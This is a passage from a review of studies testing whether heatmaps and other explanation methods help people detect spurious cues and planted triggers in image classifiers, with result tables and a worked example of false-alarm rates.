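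|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Background colour had no connection with the category, yet changing it altered almost as many answers as changing the shape of the blocks. The last column shows that changing the animal's colour moved the score in a consistent direction, while changing the background colour moved it at random.

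### What observers made of the explanations

In the 2020 experiment, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. They measured visual similarity with an index on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08. With a second ideal map, weighted by the heatmap for the background alone, every method scored at least 0.78, and one rose from 0.075 to 0.98. The second comparison mainly shows that adding an animal barely changed the heatmap, so it is weaker evidence that the heatmap was correct.

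Fifty-four people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the network's answers and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the second network's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mainly because those networks gave visibly wrong answers.

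The 2022 study tested whether people need to know what to look for. One group received a warning about possible misleading cues and the other did not. About half of the 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The study tested heatmaps made with a method called SmoothGrad and two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a network's answer depends on a concept that the user defines in advance. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer. The table gives median ratings on the same scale.

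| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with cue, no warning | Network with cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the network's answers | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people without a warning to reject the faulty network, and that only TCAV did so for people who had been warned. Even without a warning, though, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty network a median rating one point below the normal one. This difference is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because people who were warned but saw no explanation rated the faulty network one point above the normal one, and the design gives no reason to expect that.

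A rating also fails to identify people who find the cue but don't mind it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. In their main study, they therefore asked 240 people directly whether each attribute mattered to the network. They included attributes unrelated to the category so that they could measure false alarms as well as hits.

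Each person saw one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score, with no explanation. The second showed concepts that a program had extracted from the network's activations. The third showed counterfactuals, which are pictures altered step by step to change the network's score. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes how counterfactuals can expose a misleading cue. If the object stays the same and only a watermark becomes more visible, the network may be relying on the watermark.

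People did worse with the concepts than with the plain grid. Counterfactuals were about as good as the grid overall and better for some attributes. Without the grid for comparison, researchers might well have credited both methods with insights that people can get from the pictures and the network's answers.

### Heatmaps that highlight a cue the network ignores

The control network shows how often an explanation points to the cue when it should not. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues put the tag on new images and compared each heatmap with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag.

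| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dogs, the heatmaps hardly distinguished the two networks, and the gradient map matched the tag better when the network did not use it. Guided Backprop matched the tag most closely whether or not the network used it, so without a control network it would have seemed the best method.

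Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for this in *Feature salience*. They trained CNNs to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, the watermark appeared on half of each, so it gave no clue to the category, and the third had no watermarks. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture.

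| Training images | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the first group of networks had learned to use the watermark as a cue, but all five attribution methods highlighted it for all three groups. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how brightly the heatmap marked that area, while its connection with the category during training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not use the network.

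Some of this highlighting can be justified. The bottom row shows that watermarks disturbed the networks trained without them, so the heatmaps correctly indicated that the mark had an effect. The highlighting in the middle row is harder to justify, because those networks did equally well with and without the watermark. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that these networks may have processed the watermark in order to discount it, but someone looking for a misleading cue would still have drawn the wrong conclusion.

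In a well-known 2019 success for this kind of explanation, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that heatmaps for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, and they concluded that they had discovered a shortcut. Clark and colleagues used the same method with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks that were not a shortcut. The original classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the heatmap was not enough to establish that.

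Other recent results look more favourable. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), four attribution methods placed nearly all their emphasis on a coloured patch that a network did use, and almost none on the animal beside it. This shows that the methods can highlight a cue that is in use, but a coloured patch is also extremely salient, so on Clark and colleagues' account the heatmaps might look similar for a network that ignored it.

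A heatmap can also miss a cue because the cue is absent from the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a planted patch, and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Tracing one of these errors to the most influential training image, and then to the pixels that mattered in that image, revealed the patch.

Comparing explanations from two networks might help when the cue is unknown. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations differ enough between networks with and without a cue to be useful. But someone checking a single finished network rarely has a version without the cue to compare it with.

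Adebayo and colleagues advise using heatmaps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, on images that contain it. That is sensible, but anyone who already suspects the tag can test it more directly by pasting it onto other images and counting the network's answers. The experimenters used this same test to establish which cue the network relied on.

### How much a report is worth

False alarms matter most when few networks have the fault. Consider an invented example in which observers report a certain cue for 70% of the networks that use it and for 40% of those that do not. One network in ten uses the cue. Out of 1,000 networks, the results would be:

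| Invented example | Cue reported | Cue not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses the cue | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Network does not use the cue | 360 | 540 | 900 |

Observers report the cue 430 times and are right 70 times:

P(network uses cue, given a report) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.16

A report is therefore right about 16% of the time. It carries some information, because it raises the probability that the network uses the cue from 10% to 16%, and the absence of a report lowers it to about 5%. If half of the networks in an experiment used the cue, the same observers' reports would be right 64% of the time, and the explanations would look much more useful than they would be in practice.

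Cutting false alarms from 40% to 5%, with hits still at 70%, would make a report of the cue correct 61% of the time. Catching every network that used the cue, with false alarms still at 40%, would raise this figure to only 22%. Requiring a second observer to agree would raise it to 25% if the two made independent errors, but their errors probably would not be independent if both were looking at the same bright watermark.

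### Predicting a classifier after studying heatmaps

Another way to test an explanation is to ask people to predict the classifier's answers. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for three experiments and analysed the responses of about 240 in each. Participants completed three rounds, each time studying five pictures with the classifier's answers and then predicting its answers to seven new ones. They saw heatmaps only while studying, because a heatmap shown during the test could give away the answer.

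One control group studied the pictures without heatmaps. A second control group saw maps of the most eye-catching parts of each picture, made without using the classifier. If heatmaps helped only by making people pay more attention, these maps should have helped too. The other six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method.

The first classifier had to tell huskies from wolves but had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the pictures, so someone who just named the animal would score 50%. This prevents people from predicting well without finding the cue, as they could with cows that always stand on grass. The second classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people can't easily tell apart. The third was an ordinary ResNet-50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows accuracy for some of the groups,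 averaged over the three rounds.

| What people studied | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Eye-catching parts | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions for huskies and wolves. Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly improved them for leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The best method for one task could be nearly useless for another. Standard scores of how faithfully a heatmap reflects the network did not predict which methods would help people.

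Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people *where* to look but not *what* matters there. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but if both foxes have ears and the classifier responds to some detail of their shape, highlighting an ear doesn't show people which detail matters. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two categories looked. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more alike, and the regions were very alike for the foxes. The idea is plausible, but there were only three pairs of categories, and the classifiers and task difficulty also differed. A better test would be to plant a subtle change to the ear and an obvious change to the background in the same set of fox pictures.

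### Building images that reveal a planted trigger

Feature-synthesis tools construct patterns that push a network towards a chosen answer, so unlike heatmaps they do not need a picture that contains the cue. They include feature visualisation and methods adapted from research on adversarial examples. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested nine of these tools on a ResNet-50 with 12 planted triggers, each of which led the network to give an unrelated answer. The triggers included small inserted pictures, styles that covered the whole image, and ordinary objects such as a fork.

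Inserted pictures and styles triggered the planted answer in 82% to 100% of test images, but ordinary objects did so in only 31% to 43%. An observer who failed to find an ordinary object, such as a fork, was therefore looking for a cue that often had no effect.

One hundred people judged the images from each tool, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together. For each trigger they chose among eight candidates, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best tools were those that searched for adversarial patterns using an image generator, a related tool that looked for matching real photographs, and one form of feature visualisation. People found the trigger no more than half of the time with any single tool. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the trigger, a score of 50% would mean they recognised it in about 43% of cases (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.125 = 0.50). No tool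 worked for styles. Combining all nine gave the highest score, but the margin was not statistically significant.

Visualising the output unit for the planted answer helped people more than visualising ten internal units that contributed to it. Casper and colleagues think that a trigger usually affects many units, and that most internal units also respond to irrelevant things.

They also tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained the trigger, which gave the methods an advantage. Most still struggled to locate the trigger better than an edge detector did, which fits the later findings on watermarks.

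The survey could not measure false alarms, since one of the eight candidates was always right. In practice, people have no list of candidates, and the network may have no trigger. Asking people to describe the trigger in their own words and including a clean network among the trials would give a more realistic estimate.

### Whether planted cues are too simple

In 2021, *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* called for a shared collection of faulty networks but warned that results from such tests might not carry over to real cases. A planted cue is usually a single visible feature in one place, closely tied to one category, whereas natural cues overlap, vary from picture to picture and often predict the category only weakly. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults.

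If that is right, failure on planted cues should count for more than success. A heatmap that can't reveal a hospital tag is unlikely to reveal a slight difference in X-ray exposure. The results so far fit this, with heatmaps doing best on an obvious background and worst on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps could not reliably reveal a blurred background even to someone looking for it.

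But planted cues can be harder to guess than natural ones. Nobody expects a fork to make a network answer "cicada", whereas most people would guess that a cow classifier uses grass. Such prior knowledge can help people find natural cues, but it can also cause false alarms if they report grass for every cow classifier they see. How easy a cue is to find also depends on the method. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) reports that methods that look for unusual features inside a network readily found rulers in pictures of skin, while changes in brightness were easier to find by grouping the network's ways of reaching an answer.

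One response is to make planted cues more like natural ones, as Sixt and colleagues did by giving two cues to the same object, where a heatmap cannot separate colour from shape. Another is to use cues that the network learned by itself. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) removes an object part or a piece of background from a photograph and keeps the cue only if the removal changes the network's output enough. It also discards images in which the editing left conspicuous traces. The cues are then known without having been planted, but the threshold again favours strong cues, and the method can confirm only cues that someone has proposed.

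Natural cues also make false alarms harder to count. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, searched networks for misleading features without using labels for the known cue, and found some that affected the networks' answers but did not match that cue. If an observer reported such a feature, the answer key would count the report as a false alarm even though the network does use the feature. Experimenters can settle these cases before scoring the report by changing the feature in new images and checking whether the network's answers change.

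Several recent human studies did not test whether people could identify the cue a network used. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave enough information and whether they trusted the classification. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people named the object in a partly hidden picture and chose the clearest heatmap. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer, because its 200 participants had to say which category a heatmap was for, a question with a right answer. It also found that standard methods highlight parts of a picture of a horse and a dog when used to explain the category "sheep". But a person can identify the category from a heatmap of the whole dog even when the network used only the collar. Training some of the networks to rely on a collar would turn the same survey into a test of whether people find the cue.
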